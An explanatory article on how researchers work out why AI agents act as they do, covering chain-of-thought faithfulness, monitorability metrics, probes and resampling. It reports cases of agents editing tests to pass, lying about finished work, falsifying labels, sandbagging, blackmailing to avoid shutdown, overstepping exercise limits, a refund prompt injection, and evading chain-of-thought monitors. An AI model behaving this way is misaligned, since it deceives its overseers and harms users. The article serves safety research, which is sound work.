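# Understanding why AI agents decide as they do, and using that understanding to steer them

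## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, fill in forms and run experiments. A run, often called a "trajectory" in research papers, is one attempt at a task, including all the reasoning, actions and results. It can last for hours or even days. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that agents usually fail and recover repeatedly before they reach an outcome, and that the usual measure of performance, the share of tasks completed, doesn't show how or why they reached it.

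Knowing why an agent acted matters most after it has done something bad. Suppose a company catches its agent deleting the code that monitors it, as in the opening of the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. The deleted code looks the same whatever the agent's reason, but the right response depends on that reason. If the agent was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them would be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures.

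### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more of it, one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word, stored as an integer. For each new token, the model turns every token so far into a list of numbers, sends those lists through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This process is called a forward pass. The software then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes.

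A model computes with two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Training sets the parameters, and in ordinary use they stay the same throughout a run. The activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from a particular text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the activations at each layer as a function of the activations at the layer before. In most current models, each layer adds its own contribution to the activations it receives and passes on the sum, so hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + uₗ, where h stands for the activations and u for the layer's contribution. This running sum, kept separately for each token's position, is called the residual stream. An early layer might add a pattern that marks a file as a test, and a much later layer can use it. Components called attention heads also let each position draw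 on activations at earlier positions, so a sentence from thousands of words back can affect the next one.

Anyone who has the parameters can print out every one of these numbers, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nobody knows what they mean. Training produces the numbers without an engineer choosing any of them. In pre-training, according to Anthropic, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web conversations. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nanda describes the whole process as nudging the model towards better performance trillions of times.

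Such a model still only writes text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in OpenAI's coding agent. It puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either replies to the user or writes a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies to the user.

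In the notation of *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), the agent draws its next action like this:

aₜ₊₁ ∼ π(· | x, τₜ)

Here x is the task, τₜ is the list of all actions and results up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible actions. In this model, a decision is a draw from a distribution that depends on the task and all earlier actions and results.

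### What stays in view

The formula is slightly idealized, because real agents cannot take in an unlimited history. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, input and output together. When a run is about to exceed that limit, the harness replaces the history with something shorter, usually a summary that the model itself writes. This is called compaction. The model then works from the shorter version and [no longer sees](#) whatever was discarded, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains.

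*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured what is lost when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. Agents rebuilt existing command-line programs from the documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The prompt prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Yet for the models with the largest context windows, earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores, so a developer who watches only the scores would miss the lost rules. The agent's progress is saved in files it can reread, while the rules exist only in its context. In records of real users' coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions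 of what to build.

Reading the log afterwards does not always help explain a decision. According to Bolin, Codex encrypts part of the compacted history, so a user who opens the log cannot see everything the model carries forward.

### Three answers to "why did it do that?"

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that calculates delivery dates. One test expects an order placed on a Friday to be delivered on Tuesday, but the function returns Monday. The developer asks the agent to get the tests passing and to leave the test files alone. The agent tries several repairs, but none works, and at step 30 the harness compacts the context. At step 41 the agent opens the test file, changes the expected day from Tuesday to Monday, runs the tests and reports that they all pass.

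One way to explain an agent's decision is to identify what in its context led to it. Perhaps the summary at step 30 kept the request to get the tests passing but lost the rule about test files. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for the earlier events, and then the sentences within them, that drove an action, whether or not the run failed. If the explanation is right, the remedy is to change the text the agent reads, for example by restating the rule or keeping it in a file that the agent rereads.

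Another explanation describes the model's internal state at step 41. Different models act differently on the same words, so the words alone cannot explain the decision. Something in the activations made the edit more probable than another attempt at the repair. One possible remedy at this level is a probe, a small classifier that detects a property in the activations and could raise an alarm before the edit. Another is to change the activations directly.

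A third kind of explanation comes from the agent's training. Suppose that during reinforcement learning the grader checked only whether the tests passed, and some attempts that altered a test earned full marks. Training would then have made the agent more likely to alter tests. The developers would need to fix the grader and train the agent again.

All these answers can be true of the same edit, and addressing the cause identified by one may leave the other causes in place. Restating the rule may keep the agent from editing the test file this time, but the tendency it learned in training may still lead it to write a function that returns Tuesday for this one order and is wrong for every other order.

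### What rival explanations predict

People usually explain such an edit by a belief or a motive, and at least three explanations fit the invented run. The agent may have misread or lost part of its instructions. It may be seeking reward, meaning whatever a grader would score highly. Or it may believe that the test is wrong. The run alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they predict different behavior when the circumstances change.

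| Explanation | What should change the rate of edits | What the agent should write in the test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misread or lost the instructions | Restating the rule just before step 41 should end the edits | Probably the function's output, with an open mention in its report | Clearer instructions, better summaries |
| It seeks the reward | Edits should rise as the honest repair gets harder, and fall if hidden tests decide the score | Whatever makes the test pass | A better grader in training, closer checks |
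| It believes the test is wrong | A specification that confirms Tuesday should end the edits | The date it takes to be correct, even if the function still fails | The specification, and a way to dispute a test |

Reward-seeking is on the list because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues, it is a simple goal that can produce behaviour training favours without an unnecessary chain of reasoning. But saying that a model seeks reward is a claim about what it aims at now. A model with the same training history could instead edit tests from a habit that training reinforced, with no representation of a grader. The hidden tests in the table might then make no difference to its behaviour.

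The predictions are also less clear-cut than a table makes them look. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, found changes to the prompt and environment by far their best way to check a hypothesis, but warn that it can be hard to know what a change affected. For example, restating the rule about test files clears up a misunderstanding, but it also gives the agent reason to think somebody cares about those files and may look at them, which could deter an agent that seeks reward. Several causes may also act together. In one of their environments, a model added warnings to a funding email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut that to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when they removed several other factors as well.

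*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses "motive" as shorthand for a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. It distinguishes a mistake, where the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the system knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. Describing a model's beliefs and motives this way is useful as long as the description rules something out. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* shows how easily it can fail to, because one can find a plausible motive for either outcome after the event. If an agent oversteps its authority, one can write that the task mattered more to it than the boundary, and if it stops, that it understood the boundary and respected it.

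### Correlation, prediction and control

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's insides using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations. If a pattern h in the activations tends to appear in runs where the agent edits a test (outcome y), then p(y | h) differs from p(y), and an observer can use h to predict y. The middle rung covers interventions, in which somebody sets the pattern to a chosen value, written do(h), and sees whether edits become more or less common. The top rung covers claims about a single run, such as whether the agent would have left the test alone if the pattern had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. For example, a pattern may predict edits without causing them, because an earlier layer encodes something else that produces both.

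It is easy to describe an association as if it were a cause. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the logs of agents' runs for various faults. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. They report that it reduces the probability of success by 49%, which is causal wording for an association. Hard tasks could make agents lose track and also make them fail.

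A signal can predict an agent's decisions well without being a good way to change them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in the activations of Gemma, an open Google model, that correlated with the size of the model's bets across a set of gambling prompts. Pushing the activations along that direction at four strengths did not change the median bet, and pushing the other way did not produce the opposite effect. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that models represent behaviour still to come differently from behaviour already in the text, so a probe that detects when a model has edited a test may not warn that it is about to edit one.

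People also often control an agent's behavior without being able to explain it. A developer can add a sentence to the prompt and see the edits stop without knowing which of the three explanations was true. That is enough for many purposes, but an explanation also gives some guidance about cases nobody has tried yet, such as whether the same sentence will work on a harder bug or after another compaction.

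### Why long runs are harder

Harm may appear long after its cause. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues) describes an agent that makes a wrong decision, then carries it out correctly over several steps before anything visibly fails. In the invented case, the edit happens at step 41, but the summary at step 30 may have lost the rule, and the agent may have misdiagnosed the bug at step 6, so that none of its repairs could work. An investigator who studies only the edit could describe it perfectly without finding the earlier mistake that needs fixing.

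Each action also changes what the model sees next. The probability of a whole run is a product over its steps, and each step contributes two factors:

π(aₜ₊₁ | x, τₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | x, τₜ, aₜ₊₁)

The left-hand factor describes the agent's behavior, and the other is the chance that the environment (a file system, a website, another person) returns the result o. Since τₜ appears in both, a different action at step 6 changes every later factor. Two runs that diverge early soon have little in common to compare, which breaks assumptions behind several standard methods for tracing a model's computation.

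An agent's decisions also depend on chance, because each run is sampled from many possible ones, and a longer run gives an unlikely choice more opportunities to occur. If an agent had a 1% chance of taking a bad shortcut at each step, independently of the others, a run of 200 steps would contain at least one such shortcut about 87% of the time. Chance can also make an ineffective fix appear to work. Suppose the agent in the invented case edits the test in 5% of its runs. A developer who sees it happen once, rewrites the instructions and runs the task ten more times has a 60% chance of seeing no edit even if the new instructions did nothing.

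## Does the model's written reasoning say why it acted?

To find out why the agent in the delivery-date example changed Tuesday to Monday, the developer would probably start with what it wrote just before step 41. Most agents now run on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text includes "a Friday order can't take four days, so the test must be wrong" or "I can't find the bug, but the tests only have to pass", the developer has a likely explanation within a minute.

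In 2026 Anthropic examined several incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. It mainly read the models' actions together with the reasoning before each one. Claude's reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation, so Anthropic's July report attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were part of the exercise. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude had leaned towards that view in its reasoning despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

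### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory on a hard enough task. This argument is the main reason to expect the text to be informative.

The argument depends on the structure of a forward pass, in which each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at its own position in the text or at earlier ones. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next pass. Suppose, as a simplification, that each layer performs one step and each step needs the result of the one before. A model with 100 layers must then pass something through the text at least nine times to complete 1,000 steps. For a task like that, the text is part of the computation, so someone reading it can follow part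 of how the model did the task.

That covers long calculations, but a motive may not require any. In the invented case, the model could need pages of reasoning to work out why the function returns Monday, but almost none to decide to change one word in a test. A trained tendency to get tests passing by any means could sway that decision in a single forward pass without ever appearing in the written reasoning.

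In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report real cases in which an agent pretended to have done its task and its chain of thought did not reveal the lie. These cases came from an environment called Flaky-tools, where the agent cannot do the task because every tool call fails or the image it needs is missing. In their other tests of misbehaviour, the researchers found only a few cases where the chain of thought appeared not to reveal it, and those seemed to come from wrong labels. Their explanation is that in Flaky-tools the agent only has to lie about finishing, which probably takes no written reasoning.

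The amount of computation a model can do without writing is also growing. Using over 30,000 questions, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured the length of task that models can complete with no chain of thought in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and found that it has doubled roughly every year. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest a roughly tenfold jump for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Models may therefore no longer need to write out their reasoning for tasks that once required it.

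The argument also doesn't guarantee that all of the text matters. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to show that a model's activations sometimes contain the final answer while the model keeps writing as if it were still working it out, particularly on easy questions. In those cases, an investigator who treated every written step as a cause of the answer would be wrong about most of them.

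### Planted hints

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the behaviour. The best-known way to test this is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Experimenters ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask the same question with a hint added, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

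Anthropic ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning models still seem to do better than earlier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint, a user's stated preference for an answer.

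Real agents rarely see hints such as a Stanford professor's suggested answer in their prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints, looking for contradictions in their answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. Each chain of thought can look fine by itself, so a reader has to compare the two to see that something other than the written argument settled the answer. Reasoning models were again more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

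Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint studies mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any account of a computation spread over billions of numbers has to leave things out, so a missing hint doesn't make the rest false. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint far more often when given more computation. This is a fair defence of the text that is there, but somebody who wants to know why the model chose D needs the part that was left out.

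### Measuring what a reader can detect

Guan and colleagues mostly set faithfulness aside. They measure monitorability, meaning how accurately an observer can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes and does. The observer in their tests is another language model, called the monitor, and its score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of runs containing the behaviour that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of the remaining runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flips a coin has a g-mean² of 0.25, and one that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0. The more familiar F1 score depends on how common the behaviour is. A monitor that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of run has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs contain the behaviour, but only about 0.66 if one in a hundred does. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both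 cases, so researchers can use g-mean² to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

Some of the tests plant something in the input, as the hint studies did, and ask the monitor whether the planted material influenced the answer. Others use mathematics and physics problems that a model can realistically solve only with one of a few known theorems, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. The rest concern outcomes. For example, an agent whose code passes the tests for an impossible task must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to tell.

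Planted influences raise a statistical problem because the model might have picked the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the model guesses among four options without the hint. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the rate of hinted answers rises from 25% to 85%. The hint caused 94% of those answers (0.80 ÷ 0.85), but from the two rates alone the experimenters can be sure of only 71% (0.60 ÷ 0.85). Guan and colleagues therefore give full marks for sensitivity to a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers. This standard is lenient, so a monitor can get a perfect score without catching every answer the hint caused.

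With those definitions, a monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the actions and final answers. A monitor given everything generally did best. Longer chains were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute. Some of the reasoning was explicit about misconduct. On one impossible coding task, an agent considered tampering with the program's clock and wrote that "monkey patching time within solution is arguably cheating".

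Still, a monitor can detect a behaviour without explaining it. In the delivery-date case, a monitor could flag the edit from the words "I'll update the expected value", but those words are compatible with all three explanations of the edit. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an explanation by scoring whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the same output. The leading models of 2025 scored high on both, but a model's text could meet both standards even if the model reached its output by different reasoning.

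### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

In other tests, the written reasoning didn't say why the model acted. One test asks for a diagnosis and adds the patient's opinion to some prompts. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical rationale. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules, while Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint.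 OpenAI considers Astra's wording consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chains of thought on request. The test pairs ordinary questions with instructions for the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. In chains of about a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When asked to identify an official nicknamed the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then answered correctly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but Astra's results make that title less reassuring.

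A model that can reshape its reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so unprompted. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide something. When told to secretly sabotage a codebase, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor that could read the whole run. In some cases, though, Astra shortened its reasoning just because it knew about a monitor.

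OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If Astra cannot do this, the working-memory argument still holds for hard tasks. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, says OpenAI was not justified in claiming that Astra lacks this ability. The desk and mug example does not settle the question, since Astra may have known the answer without needing to reason.

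Other companies' models also leave things out. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model is aware of being tested and reasons about grading at significant rates, but does not always put this into words. Anthropic cites its own evaluations and work by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models do not write down everything they think.

### What training does to the text

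Reinforcement learning makes whatever text preceded a high score more likely. Suppose a grader reads the chain of thought and lowers an agent's score for writing that it will cheat. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. The grader rewards both equally, so training may remove the mention of cheating from the chain of thought without changing the agent's behaviour.

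Guan and colleagues deliberately rewarded a small model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and monitorability fell sharply. The chains of reasoning became much shorter, and some were just a single filler word, such as "Weasel". When they penalised only mentions of three topics, including cheating on tests, monitorability dropped slightly in one of thirteen evaluations. They suspect the effect was small because those topics seldom came up in the training tasks.

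Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the grading signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was at least the second such incident. Even a developer that hides the chain of thought from graders may affect it indirectly. A length penalty encourages the model to leave out anything the answer does not need, and habits the model learns for its final answers can carry over into its reasoning.

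None of this fully explains why Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, since OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure was involved. Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning caused no material loss of monitorability in two earlier training runs. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over the chain of thought, while better pre-training and some architecture changes help models reason without one. Its researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

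Training may instead be able to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for chains of thought that carry information about the model's output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. In one programming test, the share of target behaviour that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, though most cases still went undetected. A model could earn this reward by copying its output into its reasoning, but the detected share was still 35.6% when copied text was removed.

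### Asking the model afterwards

An investigator can also question the model directly. In Anthropic's version of the method, investigators cut off a recorded run at a point of interest, insert a message as if a person had interrupted, and sample the model's reply. They can repeat this at many points in the run and with many different questions, without changing the original run.

In preliminary tests, Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the new reasoning these prompted. This substantially improved monitorability in many environments. The answers can reveal information the model had but had no reason to write down while it was working.

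How investigators ask affects the answer, however. Anthropic often got different replies to "What's going on?" and "Are you connected to the real internet?", and Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when the investigators described its reply as a private note. A model may also stick to a false account. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, caught Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

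Even a model with no tendency to deceive may be unable to report accurately why it acted. The whole transcript is in its context when it answers, so it can construct a reasonable explanation from the text, just as an outside reader would. It might also use information that an outside reader lacks, since attention can still reach the activations from the moment of the decision. One check is to give another model the same transcript and question. If its explanations are equally accurate, the first model's answers are no evidence that it has special access to its own workings.

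Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have access to their own internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). Lindsey identified the pattern of activations for a known concept, added it to a model's activations, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the activations preceding the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant to write it, and sometimes invented a reason. So a model's reports about itself can depend on its internal state,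 but with detection this infrequent, an investigator can't assume that any particular report does.

### Why investigators still read it first

Despite these problems, Anthropic's investigators trust the chain of thought and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Results from re-running edited transcripts and from reading activations depend more on details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes monitoring the chain of thought as imperfect but surprisingly helpful, especially on the most complex tasks.

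Written reasoning can also rule out explanations. In simulated hacking exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. In the runs most likely to provoke this, Astra's reasoning always included discussion of the task's limits, but Astra often went beyond them. That makes it hard to argue that the agent had overlooked the question. Its actions alone could not have shown this. The reasoning also frequently included the possibility that everything was simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much that influenced Astra's actions.

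A model's written reasoning can also reveal more than the output the user sees. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, when Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue a run that already contained small acts of research sabotage, a late version kept sabotaging in 7% of cases. In those cases, its visible output was much more likely than earlier models' to conflict with its chain of thought, so the sabotage would have been easier to miss from the output alone.

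An admission in the chain of thought is therefore much better evidence than silence. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge, and wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." before giving the wrong answer. If it hadn't written that, its deliberate mistake would have looked like an honest one. But an admission doesn't show whether the sentence led to the choice or only accompanied it. To find out, an investigator has to re-run the model from that point with the sentence changed or removed.

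## Which step in a long run decided the outcome?

Suppose the developer in the delivery-date example reads backwards from the edit at step 41 and stops at step 12, where the agent wrote "the function looks right, so the day in the test may be out of date". This remark may have led to the edit, or it may have changed nothing. To find out, the developer can rerun the agent from step 12 many times, with the remark and without it. Researchers call this resampling.

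### How resampling works

1. Choose a step in the recorded run and keep everything before it exactly as it was, including the results of the agent's tool calls.
2. Leave the chosen step in place, let the agent carry on to the end of the task, and repeat this many times.
3. Return to the same point, have the model write a different step instead, and let the agent carry on to the end, as many times as before.
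4. Compare how often each outcome occurs in the two sets of continuations.

The simplest measure of a step's importance is the change in the probability of one outcome, such as an edited test. When there are several possible outcomes, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of outcome a with the step replaced, and Q(a) is its probability with the step kept. The divergence is zero if replacing the step doesn't change these probabilities, and it grows the more the two distributions differ.

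Say the agent edits the test in 60 of 100 continuations with step 12 in place, and in 10 of 100 with it replaced. The difference is 50 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 points, so the true difference probably lies between 39 and 61 points. The KL divergence is about 0.55.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. Given the steps before it, writing step 12 made the edit much more likely. If the true rates are 60% with step 12 and 10% without it, at least five in six of the edits that follow step 12 would not have happened otherwise.

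But the developer still doesn't know how the remark had this effect. It may have convinced the agent that the test was wrong, or it may have given an agent already trying to get the tests to pass an excuse to change one. The result also doesn't explain why the agent wrote the remark, which may have resulted from a misdiagnosis at step 6. And the ten edits without step 12 show that the agent can decide to edit the test without the remark.

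The statistical evidence is also weaker if the developer picked step 12 by testing all 41 steps. At the usual 95% confidence level, about two of the steps would appear to matter by chance even if none did. An effect of 50 points would still be convincing, but the developer should check a smaller one by repeating the test with fresh continuations.

### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to single answers, one sentence at a time. They took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect answer to each. They sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of these answers, which averaged 144 sentences.

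When a model rewrites a sentence, it often produces nearly the same one, which is little help in learning what would happen without that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted only replacements that differed sufficiently from the original.

Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations mattered most. When importance was measured by resampling, the most important sentences were those in which the model set out a plan or expressed doubt about its earlier work. A calculation can be necessary for the answer and still be inevitable once the model has chosen its plan.

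One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started by assuming that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and leading zeros don't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached 19 steadily fell. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 didn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

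A sentence can also predict the outcome almost perfectly while barely influencing it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the applicant 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified did make rejection more likely.

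### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues removed the idea each time it reappeared and resampled from that point until it no longer reappeared. They call the number of removals needed the sentence's resilience. To measure the sentence's importance, they used only continuations in which the idea never came back.

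They tried this on a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning can include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which readers might take as the motive.

The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after about one to four removals, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Fully removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger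 effect on the outcome.

This is good evidence that the statements about survival did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about whether the models were trying to survive, since such a tendency could influence behavior through the activations without depending on any sentence. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim it settles the question.

### Why handwritten edits mislead

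It would be easier to type in a replacement for step 12, such as "I should leave the test alone and look at the function again", than to sample one from the model. Macar and colleagues tested whether this works by inserting sentences at important points in the blackmail runs that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from other models or from a different run of the same model. The effects on blackmail clustered near zero.

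They then had the model itself write many possible next sentences at the same point, and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some kinds of sentence stopped the blackmail entirely. An edit is called on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it there, and off-policy if not. Off-policy sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the model ignored or soon overwrote them. Handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next line or two almost as often as the model's own (65% against 67% in the blackmail runs), so after a handwritten sentence the model apparently often returned to its earlier plan later on.

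A developer who types in a warning and sees the same number of edits therefore shouldn't conclude that the agent's reasoning has no influence. With the on-policy method, however, the developer may need hundreds of samples to find a few usable replacements if the model almost never writes a step 12 without the remark.

### From sentences to an agent's steps

A step in an agent's run usually includes an action and a result from outside the model, so researchers can change more than the text the model writes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five interventions: redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the earlier context, or use a different model from that step onwards. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses a narrow version of the third on search agents. It deletes one of ten documents from the results at one step and replays the run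 from there to see what the agent would have done without that document.

Shah's main example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but by then the agent has already decided to do it.

Finding that decision is hard because Shah compares the new continuations with the recorded run, in which the refund certainly happened. Redrawing the harmless order look-up also gives the agent another chance at the decision that follows, so the look-up appears to matter too. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance can explain. The test of step 12 avoids the problem differently, because the agent redraws every later step in both sets of continuations.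 Under Shah's rule, more continuations let an investigator detect smaller effects, so the chosen step will tend to move later in the run.

Some failures need two mistakes. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the outcome is bad only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The bad outcome is certain with both mistakes in place and has a 9% probability when both steps are redrawn, so the mistakes together account for 91 percentage points. Redrawing B alone lowers the probability by 70 points, while redrawing from A onwards, which also redraws B, lowers it by 91. Adding these two reductions assigns 161 points of blame, although the total effect is only 91.

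Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed in place. Fixing A first raises the probability from 9% to 30%, and fixing it after B raises it from 30% to 100%. A's share is the average of those gains, 21 and 70 points, which is 45.5, and B's share is the same. Shah's program estimated 44 and 45. These tests show that the method works when somebody has planted the cause, but Shah did not check it against real failures with known causes.

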